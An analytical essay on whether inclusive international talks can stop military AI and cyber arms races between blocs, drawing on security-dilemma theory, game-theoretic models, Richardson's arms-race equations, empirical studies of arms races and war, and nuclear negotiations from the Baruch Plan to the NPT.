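# Can Inclusive Talks on AI and Cybersecurity Prevent a Military Spiral Between Blocs?

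## The claim and what would have to be true

In a military spiral, two rivals each arm in reaction to the other, and both end up less secure. The rivals may be single states or blocs, which are groups of states that plan their security together against a common rival, as the United States and its allies do. Many governments and researchers believe that an inclusive forum, a negotiation open to all states including the rivals, can stop a spiral in cyber forces or military AI. Military AI covers any AI that armed forces use, from logistics to weapons. Critics reply that such talks are slow, that a single state can block any decision under a consensus rule, and that agreements restrain only the states willing to follow them.

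Suppose one alliance gives its air forces an AI system that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images within minutes, so that it can stop an attack. Planners in the rival bloc notice that the system could also find their launchers before a first strike. They rush out a targeting system of their own and cut the time their commanders have to decide whether to fire. The alliance takes this as proof that it needed its system all along. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, reasoned along similar lines at a summit on military AI in February 2026. "Russia and China are moving very fast," he said, and concluded that progress in developing AI was urgent. He added that the same speed made work on responsible use more urgent too, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported.

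For inclusive talks to prevent a war that starts this way, four things have to be true:

1. Governments in one bloc read the other bloc's buildup as a threat.
2. They answer with a matching response, a buildup that the rival's buildup caused, as distinct from one that merely happened at the same time.
3. The mutual buildup makes war likelier.
4. An inclusive forum can break at least one of the first three links.

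The claim fails if any of its conditions is false. If two blocs arm for reasons other than fear of each other, such as a third enemy or a domestic arms industry, talks about that fear can do little to slow the buildup. If arming makes both blocs harder to attack, it wastes money but may not make war more likely.

### Why a defensive buildup alarms the other side

Link one rests on the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to defend itself make others less secure. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. A year later, the historian Herbert Butterfield described how each side in this dilemma feels its own fear vividly but cannot feel the other's, and so cannot see why its weapons should worry anyone.

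Robert Jervis (1978) gave the idea its standard form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but states have few such measures, since most forces that can protect a country can also hurt its neighbours. Leaders make this problem worse when they think their peaceful aims are obvious, because they then conclude that only an aggressor could object to their weapons and treat the objection as evidence of hostility. In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis (1976) argued that leaders' images of themselves and their rivals also become harder to correct over time.

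Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (online 2011) argues that the trap does not need biased leaders. In its model, neither side knows the other's aims, and a buildup rationally provokes fear. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a government puts the chance that its rival is aggressive at 20 percent. It believes that an aggressive rival would certainly build a new weapon, while a peaceful one would build it half the time. If the rival builds, the chance that it is aggressive rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33 percent. If the rival holds back, the chance drops to zero. The government can therefore become more fearful without anyone making a mistake. Reassuring speeches will not repair the damage, because an aggressor could give them too. Conduct that an aggressor would be reluctant to copy does help, and holding back can be an example.

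### Firmness or restraint

Threats will make a fearful rival more afraid, while restraint will encourage an ambitious one. Jervis built two models of how wars start around this difference, and MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) compares them.

In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival and expects better behaviour. The rival, angry or frightened, widens its aims or grows readier to fight. The first government decides its punishment was too mild and adds more, until two sides with only minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession to a rival. The rival believes its threats won the concession, so it threatens again and asks for more. When the government finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it, pushes too far and starts a war that both had hoped to avoid.

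Whether a policy preserves or destroys peace therefore depends on the rival. According to the handout, which model fits depends on whether the other state has large aims beyond those it declares and whether it sees itself as an aggressor. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because such a state is only probing. Some aggressors sincerely believe they are the injured party, and conciliation may be safer with them. The other state's strength also matters, because a strong state is more likely to think its threats won the concession. So does what is conceded, because an asset that adds to the rival's power lets it take later what it could not take before. A lead in computing power for military AI could be such an asset.

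These questions are hard to answer from outside, and governments err in both directions. Jervis, who popularized the idea of the security dilemma, warned that a government too alert to it may mistake a real aggressor for a frightened defender. Both threats and concessions make some rivals worse, a case the handout allows for. A state that is both greedy and afraid would be one example.

Talks can be a remedy outside the spiral model too, because a limit that binds both sides equally differs from a one-sided concession, and a government can negotiate such a limit while keeping its forces strong. But without verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, the honest side has made a one-sided concession.

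### Two games, and what talk can do in each

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, makes the conditions for talks to succeed more exact. In the tables below, blocs A and B each choose to hold back or build. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's; higher is better. The ranking of the payoffs follows Jervis, but their sizes are only illustrative.

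Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

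In the first case, the prisoner's dilemma, let p be A's estimate of the chance that B holds back. Holding back earns A an average of 3p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 2p. Building earns 4p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + 2p. Building is better by one point whatever p is, so A does better by building even if it fully believes B's promise of restraint. Since the same holds for B, both build and each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if both had held back.

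In the stag hunt, holding back earns A 1 + 3p and building earns 2 + p, where p is the probability A assigns to B holding back, so A should hold back whenever p is above one half. Both sides holding back and both sides building are stable outcomes, because neither side gains by switching alone. Two blocs can keep building for years just because each expects the other to build, even though both would do better holding back. Talks that raise both sides' estimates above one half can lead them to stop.

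Talk can still fail there, because a bloc that means to build also wants its rival to hold back (3 is better than 2) and so has a reason to lie. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models this problem. Each side has a small chance of being a committed armer, which prefers new weapons whatever the other does. Under some conditions that small chance makes an arms race certain, because each side fears that the other is a committed armer or will arm out of the same fear. Yet if committed armers are rare enough, messages that are not binding and have no direct effect on either side's payoffs can bring the probability of a race close to zero. The messages carry information because different governments want different things from the exchange. As Baliga and Sjöström describe them, a very tough government and a normal one mainly want the rival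 not to arm, while a government in between mainly wants to know what the rival will do so that it can do the same. The model also always has an outcome in which both sides ignore each other's messages.

Brekelmans described the blocs' situation as a "prisoner's dilemma", as does *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). The paper defines a side's security as its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times the rival's capability. A side that slows down for safety while the other races immediately becomes less secure by that measure. This conclusion follows from a formula that has no term for a disaster that strikes both sides. Katzke and Futerman make that disaster central to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous to everyone that each state would rather stop if the other stopped, which makes the race a stag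 hunt.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) fits both views into one model. Two states each race or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and rate the harm from a catastrophe as low, a race is the only stable outcome. When they rate it higher, both may prefer a joint pause and lack only trust. In a third outcome, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard keeps racing to overtake it. This should worry negotiators more than it seems to have done. Talks cannot dissuade the laggard, because racing becomes more attractive as it grows more confident that the leader will hold back.

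The stag-hunt reading looks weaker for present-day weapons. Losing control of a superintelligence would ruin both sides, whereas a targeting system that fails may kill many people without threatening the survival of the state that built it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, makes a similar distinction. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The benchmark classifies this as a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that builds the weapons alone gains a decisive edge in the air. It classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These are its designers' classifications, and nobody has measured the preferences of actual governments. Still, they suggest that talks are more likely to succeed on testing and accident prevention than on the weapons themselves.

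Talk alone does not resolve a prisoner's dilemma, but repeating the game can. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the current one, and suppose both sides hold back until somebody builds, then build in every later round. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when d is at least one half. That result assumes that the other side notices the cheating within one round. Slower detection requires both governments to be more patient. If noticing takes three rounds, the cheater gets 4 in each of them, and d has to be at least about 0.79.

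The other way is to change the payoffs. If inspectors would catch a secret buildup before it gave much advantage, the payoff for building alone might fall from 4 to 2.5, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, in which talk can work. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could do this when states believe their survival is at stake. If they are right, a forum can help only where the blocs are already in a stag hunt.

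Jervis also discusses chicken, a game in which the worst result for each side is that both build. In this game, a bloc that expects its rival to build does best by not building. Link two then fails because the bloc doesn't match its rival's buildup, and a show of resolve may work better than an invitation to talks.

### When the weapons favour attack

Jervis identifies two features of military technology that affect how dangerous a military spiral is: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell forces meant for attack from forces meant for defence.

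The balance of attack and defence affects arms races through cost. Suppose one side adds $100 million of attacking forces and the other can cancel their effect with $50 million of defences. If the first side responds in the same proportion, it adds $25 million, and the additions keep shrinking as total spending approaches $200 million. If cancelling each dollar takes $1.20 instead, the additions keep growing, from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million. Lewis Fry Richardson turned this kind of reasoning into a system of equations. Strong defences also reduce how confident a state must be that the other will hold back before it does the same. In the stag hunt, if the payoff for holding back alone rises from 1 to 1.5 because a state caught unprepared could still protect itself, the confidence A needs falls from one half to one third.

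The balance also affects link three, because it changes how much a state gains by moving first. Van Evera's *Military Power and the Causes of War* describes two routes to war. A state may strike because striking first wins, or because it fears that the other side is about to strike. The second route can lead to war even if neither side is an aggressor. The same quantity of weapons is much less dangerous where a surprise attack gains little, so a mutual buildup need not make war more likely.

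If attacking and defending forces look different, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor gives warning by what it buys. Jervis describes four worlds, depending on whether attack or defence is stronger and whether their forces look different. The worst is when attack is stronger and the forces look alike, because a peaceful state then buys what an aggressor buys and has reason to strike early. When defence is stronger and the forces look different, states are doubly safe. When defence is stronger but the forces look alike, the dilemma remains, but it is milder and careful governments can manage it. Jervis thought most periods resembled this. When attack is stronger but the forces look different, states get warning but may still face aggression.

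Military AI is hard to observe. The same image-recognition software can steer an interceptor or a strike drone, and switching its task may produce no visible change. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong. Both sides may then expect to win. Whether AI favours attack is less clear. Some analysts fear that it will find hidden submarines and missile launchers, but the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. Rendall and colleagues add that even groundless fears of a first strike can make states quick to use force in a crisis. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up military AI competition by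 showing what works on the battlefield, but they say the effect on great-power war depends partly on the same open question of whether AI favours attack.

### What a forum can supply, and what would count as success

A forum has five things to offer, and they act at different points:

- Information acts on link one, the reading of a buildup as a threat. Data exchanges and notifications are confidence-building measures, steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival. Jervis expects inspection to ease present worries and give warning of later dangers, though no inspector can report what a government will want in ten years.
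- Limits act on link two, the matching response, by giving each side less to match. If they fall on weapons suited to surprise attack, they act on link three as well. Jervis also recommends splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that a betrayal at any one step costs little.
- Crisis channels, such as hotlines, act on link three. They do nothing to slow a buildup, but they give leaders a way to ask what a radar track or a network intrusion means before they respond to it.
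- Norms, agreed standards of behaviour that are not legally binding, act mostly on link two. A state that exploits others' restraint can lose prestige and drive them to arm against it, which lowers the gain from building alone. Norms about how states use a weapon can act on link three too.
- Legitimacy also acts on link two. A government that follows a rule most of the world accepted can hold back without appearing to yield to its rival's threats, and in the deterrence model that appearance is what invites the next demand.

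Two rivals can arrange the first three between themselves, as the United States and China have begun to do with a channel on AI. Wide membership adds most to norms and legitimacy, and it helps with limits when third states could supply or copy the weapon. It also brings in more governments with a reason to object, and under a consensus rule any of them can block a limit, including the state that gains most from building the weapon.

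The talks could succeed by slowing the military buildup, making crises less frequent, or keeping crises contained. A signed declaration is only a means to these outcomes. Each outcome has to be compared with what would have happened without the talks, because spending may slow when a government runs short of money, and a year without a crisis may be due more to deterrence than to diplomacy. Containment is the hardest to credit to the talks, because most crises end short of war anyway. Better evidence would be a record of officials using a channel or invoking a rule that the talks created, at a time when escalation (a move to a more intense or wider use of force) was a real possibility.

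## The arms race in equations, and how the theory was tested

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, started writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He developed them between the wars, but they reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death. His arms race model puts numbers on link two, the matching response. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, says the model has prompted much more statistical work than the game theory of arms races has.

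The model has one equation for each rival:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the quantity of arms that bloc A has, y is the quantity that bloc B has, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those quantities change. The other letters stand for the pressures on each bloc:

- k is A's sensitivity to B's arms, and l is B's sensitivity to A's. Before the First World War, for example, Britain aimed to keep a navy as large as the next two combined, so a rival's new battleships called for new British ones.
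- a and b are what Richardson called fatigue. The more arms a bloc already has, the more they cost and the harder it is to add others.
- g and h are grievances, meaning what each bloc would add even if neither had any weapons. They are negative when a bloc is content.

### When a race settles

If A acquires one extra unit of arms and keeps it, B's arms eventually rise by l/b, because they stop changing when by = lx + h. Likewise, each unit that B adds raises A's arms by k/a, so A's extra unit leads A to add another kl/(ab) units. As in the earlier example of attacking forces and defences, the rounds shrink and the race settles if kl/(ab) is below one, and the rounds grow if it is above one.

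The algebra gives the same answer. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the only pair of levels at which neither side moves:

x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y₀ = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

Let X and Y be the distances of x and y from those levels. The grievances cancel, which leaves dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Now look for solutions in which both distances change in proportion to e^(λt). These exist only when (λ + a)(λ + b) = kl, a quadratic equation whose larger root is

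λ = ½[−(a + b) + √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

The distances shrink if this root is negative, which requires (a − b)² + 4kl to be less than (a + b)². This simplifies to ab > kl, so the race settles when the product of the fatigue coefficients is greater than the product of the sensitivity coefficients.

For example, let a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, and let both blocs start with no arms. The table shows each bloc's level of arms after five years, ten years and in the long run.

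| k and l | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 43 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 86 | 319 | no limit |

Raising the sensitivities from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the final level by two and a half, and if they rise past 1 there is no final level.

### What negotiators could change

Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Diplomacy could therefore change the numbers in them. Data exchanges might lower k and l by making each bloc less alarmed at the other's weapons, and settling a border dispute might lower g and h.

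With k and l at 0.8, halving both grievances halves the final level, from 50 to 25. With k and l at 1.2, the same concession leaves each bloc with 160 units after ten years instead of 319, but its arms still grow without limit. To stop that race, negotiators have to lower at least one of the sensitivities. An agreement that reassured only one bloc could be enough, because stability depends on the product kl. If k stays at 1.2 and l falls to 0.5, for example, A settles at 55 and B at 37.5.

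Cutting weapons without changing anything else often achieves little. If two blocs at 50 scrapped everything while k and l stayed at 0.8 and the grievances at 10, they would be back at 25 within three and a half years. A cut can work when two blocs are content and want nothing from each other (g = h = −5) but are very sensitive to each other's arms (k = l = 1.2). Their balance point of 25 is unstable, so both arm without limit if each starts at 30, but disarm if each starts at 20. A negotiated cut of one third, from 30 to 20, would therefore end this race for good. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive aims is really only defensiveness.

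Stability also depends on what each side is trying to achieve. If a bloc responds only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, k(y − x) replaces ky, which has the same effect as adding k to the bloc's fatigue. When both blocs do this, the condition for stability becomes (a + k)(b + l) > kl, which always holds. Two blocs that want only parity therefore never build up arms without limit, however strongly each reacts to the other. Richardson thought such rivalry had some effect, but he rejected it as a full explanation because arms races do happen.

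The number of rivals matters too. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair is stable. If k = 0.6 for every pair, with fatigue at 1 and grievances at 10, two rivals settle at 25 each. With three, each country faces twice as many hostile arms, so its total sensitivity is 1.2 and the race grows without limit. This is an argument for wide membership in talks among states that arm against one another, but not for including a country that nobody arms against, since it would not change the result.

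### Richardson's own test

Richardson tried the model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that both alliances had the same sensitivity and the same fatigue. Adding the two equations then gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

He also counted trade as the opposite of a threat, so that x and y became defence spending minus exports to the other side, and he treated the exports as constant. If the model is right, a graph of the yearly rise in total spending against the total itself should be a straight line, with an upward slope if the race is unstable. His line has a slope of about 0.73 a year and reaches zero at about £195 million. It fits very well:

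| Years | Average total (£ million) | Actual rise (£ million) | Rise on the line (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1910–11 | 209.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| 1912–13 | 263.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

Richardson concluded that the goodwill between the alliances would just have offset £195 million of defence spending. The four countries spent £199 million in 1909. On his reading, the balance point was unstable, and spending about 2 percent above it was enough to start the arms race.

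Few historians would accept this, and the fit is much weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only four points. More seriously, adding the two alliances together hides whether either reacted to the other. The line gives only the difference k − a. If k were zero and each country's arms industry pushed its own budget up year after year, the graph could look the same. Smith calls this an identification problem, meaning that very different causes produce the same data. Two countries arming against a third could also produce the same data.

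### Did rivals react to each other?

A better test keeps the two countries' spending separate and measures whether one country's past spending improves a forecast of the other's, beyond what the other's own past spending predicts. In *Arms Race Modeling*, Majeski and Jones (1981) applied a test of this type to twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly describe as racing. They found that the two sides' spending was independent in most of the pairs.

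Later work has not given the equations much more support. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of any stable relationship between rivals' military budgets over time. The closest case was India and Pakistan, whose spending from 1962 to 1997 looked like action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

American officials believed that they were in a race with the Soviet Union. Alain Enthoven, an aide to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, thought that every precaution by one side would prompt a precaution by the other. *Deterrence and the Arms Race* (Kugler, Organski and Fox, 1980) contrasts his view with a domestic explanation, in which officials start from last year's budget. The armed services, their allies in government and powerful clients push for more, while other departments compete for the same money and keep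 the increases small. If so, both superpowers' budgets could rise every year without either country paying much attention to the other.

Kugler and colleagues also noted that if mutual fear of nuclear weapons keeps the peace, each side should be adjusting its forces to the other's. If the two sides are not doing so, the lack of a spiral is also evidence against the theory that these weapons deter.

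The two explanations can both be true. The Reactive Linkage Model is a set of equations for US defence budgets from 1954 to 1973. In the model, the armed services request money according to what they expect the Soviet Union to spend, and the Defense Department, the president and Congress then change the request. The model's estimates were close to actual budgets, although budgets that change slowly are easy to forecast. If the model is right, k depends partly on domestic politics. Talks could still lower American spending by lowering the services' estimates of future Soviet spending, but a president or Congress with other reasons to spend could cancel the effect.

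The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a US institute that argues for strong nuclear forces, makes a stronger criticism. NIPP (2021) denies that American programmes were the main cause of Soviet ones, citing cases in which the United States acted and the Soviet Union did not respond, and others in which the United States held back and the Soviet Union built. These cases rule out a law that restraint always produces restraint, but they do not show that the Soviet Union never reacted, because a reaction can take years. For example, the Soviet missile buildup of the late 1960s continued after the United States had stopped adding land-based launchers. This could mean that American restraint failed, or it could have been a delayed response to the American buildup of the early 1960s.

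The statistical studies have a similar weakness, because yearly budgets are a crude measure of threat. A government may answer a new missile with a new radar and pay for it by cancelling something else, so its total spending stays flat even though it has reacted strongly. The results also depend on the exchange rate used to compare budgets and the number of years allowed for a response. Smith warns that researchers can keep adjusting such choices until the results match what they already believed. The studies therefore do not rule out real reactions, but they do not support the assumption that a rival's budget is the main driver of a government's own.

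### Do arms races end in war?

Richardson's equations describe arming but not the decision to attack, so even a perfect model of arming would not establish link three. One critic told Richardson that endless growth in military spending sounded more like bankruptcy than war. He replied that no state had ever gone bankrupt from an arms race, and that the strain of one could make war feel like a relief. He also reported that historians mention an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he thought they might have missed some.

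Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, ran the first widely noticed statistical test. He took 99 serious disputes between major powers and fitted curves to each side's military spending to decide whether the two sides had been racing. Of the 28 disputes that followed a race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

Those numbers drew a lot of criticism. Other researchers could not reproduce Wallace's index, which may have counted cases where only one side was arming. He had also split the two world wars into many pairs of countries, and each pair counted as a separate success for his theory. One of his cases was the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, when the world war was almost over. Paul Diehl recoded the disputes in 1983, required a buildup on both sides, and found almost no relationship between arms races and war. Nine of the 12 wars in his sample came without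 a mutual buildup.

Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation with every combination, and removing the controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table below includes one of her tests, which uses Diehl's measure on a larger set of disputes.

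| | Wars among disputes after an arms race | Wars among other disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that roughly a quarter of disputes after an arms race became wars. But Diehl had only 13 such disputes, and if arms races had no effect, chance would produce a difference in war rates as large as the one he found about three times in ten. For Sample's larger set, the corresponding figure is about three in ten thousand. It seems fair to conclude that disputes are more likely to become wars after an arms race, but that Wallace greatly exaggerated the effect.

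None of these counts is quite a test of Richardson's idea. He thought the dangerous races were those in which spending rises faster each year, as it did before 1914. Later researchers have mostly measured how much spending rose each year without checking whether the rise was speeding up. Samuel Huntington argued in a 1958 essay, reprinted in FAS's *End of the Arms Race* (1987), that races to have more weapons are more likely to end in war than races to have better ones, and that the danger falls as a race goes on.

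### States that expect war arm first

Arming and war might be correlated even if arming had no effect on the risk of war. Suppose there are 100 pairs of bitter rivals and 100 pairs of mild rivals, and that 30 percent of the bitter pairs and 5 percent of the mild pairs will fight whether or not they arm. Suppose also that 60 of the bitter pairs arm, but only 20 of the mild pairs do. Then 19 of the 80 pairs that armed go to war (24 percent), compared with 16 of the 120 that did not (13 percent). Arming appears to nearly double the risk, although it has no effect in this example.

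Starting from a list of disputes creates another bias. If arms prevent disputes, the cases in which they worked are missing from the list. In a hypothetical set of 200 pairs of rivals, 100 arm and 100 don't. Arming makes most of the first group cautious, so only 10 have a dispute, and 3 of those go to war. In the group that doesn't arm, 50 have a dispute and 5 of those go to war. A researcher who counts only disputes will find that 30 percent became wars after arming and 10 percent without it, even though the pairs that armed had fewer wars.

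Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, designed their study around these problems. They identified arms races without looking at whether a dispute followed, and studied pairs of states that were already strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993. This let them test whether arms races made disputes less likely. They found that races were associated with more disputes and more wars. They also modelled the start of disputes separately from the step to war, in case hostility between the rivals explained both the arms and the fighting, and again found no sign that races deterred conflict.

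This is the best of the tests described here, and it counts against the belief that preparing for war keeps the peace. It does not fully establish that arms races cause war, because some rivals are much more hostile than others, and a government that has secretly decided on war will arm for it. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had asked whether arms races lead to war directly, lead to it indirectly, or merely accompany it, and scholars still disagree. Some evidence also suggests that nuclear weapons reduce the danger, so figures that go back to 1816 may overstate the risk for today's nuclear powers.

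### When a buildup is the safer choice

Even if arms races cause some wars, some of the governments in them may have been right to arm. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, judges a buildup by whether it was the best policy available to the state that chose it. When a state's situation requires more arms, building them is the best choice even if it might provoke a war. A race is dangerous when a state arms without needing to, because it makes war more likely for no gain.

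In a made-up example, a weak state next to an ambitious neighbour faces a 20 percent chance of invasion. A buildup would cut that to 8 percent but add a 5 percent chance of a war that the neighbour starts out of fear. The total falls to 13 percent, so the state should arm. If an ocean separated the two, the chance of invasion would be only 4 percent. The same buildup might cut that to 2 percent but still add 5, raising the total to 7 percent, so the state should not arm. Both buildups would look alike in a table of arms races and wars.

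Glaser's account in GW Research explains what moves a state from one case to the other. A richer state is more likely to win a race, but distance, especially across water, also matters because it makes a country harder to attack. A nuclear force that can retaliate may protect a state even from a much stronger rival. States with these advantages can safely show more restraint, and have more to gain from talks than from a race they do not need.

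Very low levels of arms can carry their own risk. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) models states that choose in each period whether to build and whether to attack. They may build until neither could gain enough from a sudden extra buildup to make an attack worthwhile, and then stop. Suppose a state can add 20 weapons before its rival notices. If each side starts with 10, the cheater gets a three-to-one advantage, but if each starts with 200, the advantage is only 1.1 to 1. A treaty with very low limits therefore needs faster inspection than one with high limits, and without it the treaty could make an attack more tempting.

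### What this supports

The research on link two suggests that rivals sometimes react to each other's spending, but not as a rule. India and Pakistan seem to have done so for decades, but in most of the pairs that Majeski and Jones tested, the expected reaction did not appear. Anyone who wants talks to slow a particular buildup should first find evidence that the rival's buildup is causing it. Budgets that rise together are poor evidence of this, and records of a government choosing a weapon because its rival had one would be much better.

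Link three has more support, though the effect is moderate. In Sample's figures, 39 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, and 17 of the 31 wars had no race before them. If arms races caused the whole difference in war rates between disputes with and without a prior race, then four or five of those 53 disputes would have become wars without the races, instead of 14. Talks that stopped every race would therefore have prevented about ten of the 31 wars. The number would be smaller if hostility explains part of the difference, and larger if races also cause disputes to break out, which the results of Gibler and colleagues make plausible.

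## Nuclear talks, 1946 to 2026: what open forums achieved and what two powers achieved

Nuclear negotiations are the longest test of link four, whether talks can break a spiral. Governments have held them for eighty years in almost every format, from conferences open to 191 states to private meetings between one American and one Soviet official, so the results of different formats can be compared.

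### One authority for the whole world

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and before any talks began, the Soviet Union sped up its own bomb project and Britain restarted one, according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Stalin still agreed in December to a UN commission on atomic energy. It had only twelve members, the eleven states then on the Security Council plus Canada, but its task was to write rules for every country.

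The American proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to prove that somebody meant to divert material to bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 therefore proposed that an international authority own every dangerous stage, from the mines to the plants that make bomb material. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, and inspectors can find a plant more easily than they can prove intent. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have plants too and some time to react.

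Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the commission on 14 June 1946 and called the decision "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He added punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, with inspection to follow and the veto kept in place.

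The order of steps in each plan left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had its bombs (nine in mid-1946) and knew how to make more. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs before any inspector could see how far Soviet scientists had got. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the dispute, because the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

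*The Baruch Plan*, a study by the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, describes the plan as an early, serious attempt to stop the arms race, which followed after the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would not have saved it. They call the failure "overdetermined" because the American and Soviet governments expected very different things, had conflicting interests around the world and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for the plan, and that July it tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll while the plan was still under discussion.

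A softer line on the veto would have removed the most famous objection, but Soviet diplomats also rejected foreign ownership of their nuclear industry, and it is hard to imagine the US Senate agreeing to disarm first. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Still, the situation looks like a prisoner's dilemma with a dangerous transition added, and neither government had reason to think it could survive that transition if the other cheated.

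### A test ban and a treaty against spread

Negotiators then tried for a narrower agreement, a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had discussed one since 1958, partly before a committee in Geneva with five members from each alliance and eight neutral ones. They disagreed about how many visits foreign inspectors could make each year to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. In July 1963 the three powers met on their own in Moscow and settled the dispute in under two weeks by leaving underground tests out of the ban.

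The treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space, where each side could detect violations with its own instruments. More than a hundred states later joined, though France and China refused. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. About two thirds of all American nuclear tests took place underground after the treaty.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, mixed the two formats more evenly. The superpowers wrote most of it. The Soviet Union badly wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the talks progressed once Washington dropped a plan for a jointly run NATO nuclear force. In August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts to the eighteen-nation committee, where other governments won significant changes. A vague hope for disarmament in the preamble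 became a binding duty to negotiate, and an initial term of 25 years replaced an unlimited one. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material, while the five states that already had such weapons keep them.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The NPT is only part of the reason, because alliances, cost and American pressure also discouraged governments from building them. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991. But South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty, and a region is safer when its members can check that none of them is building a bomb. The NPT also eased one of the worst fears between the blocs, that West Germany would get a bomb, but it did not cap the arsenals of the states that were racing.

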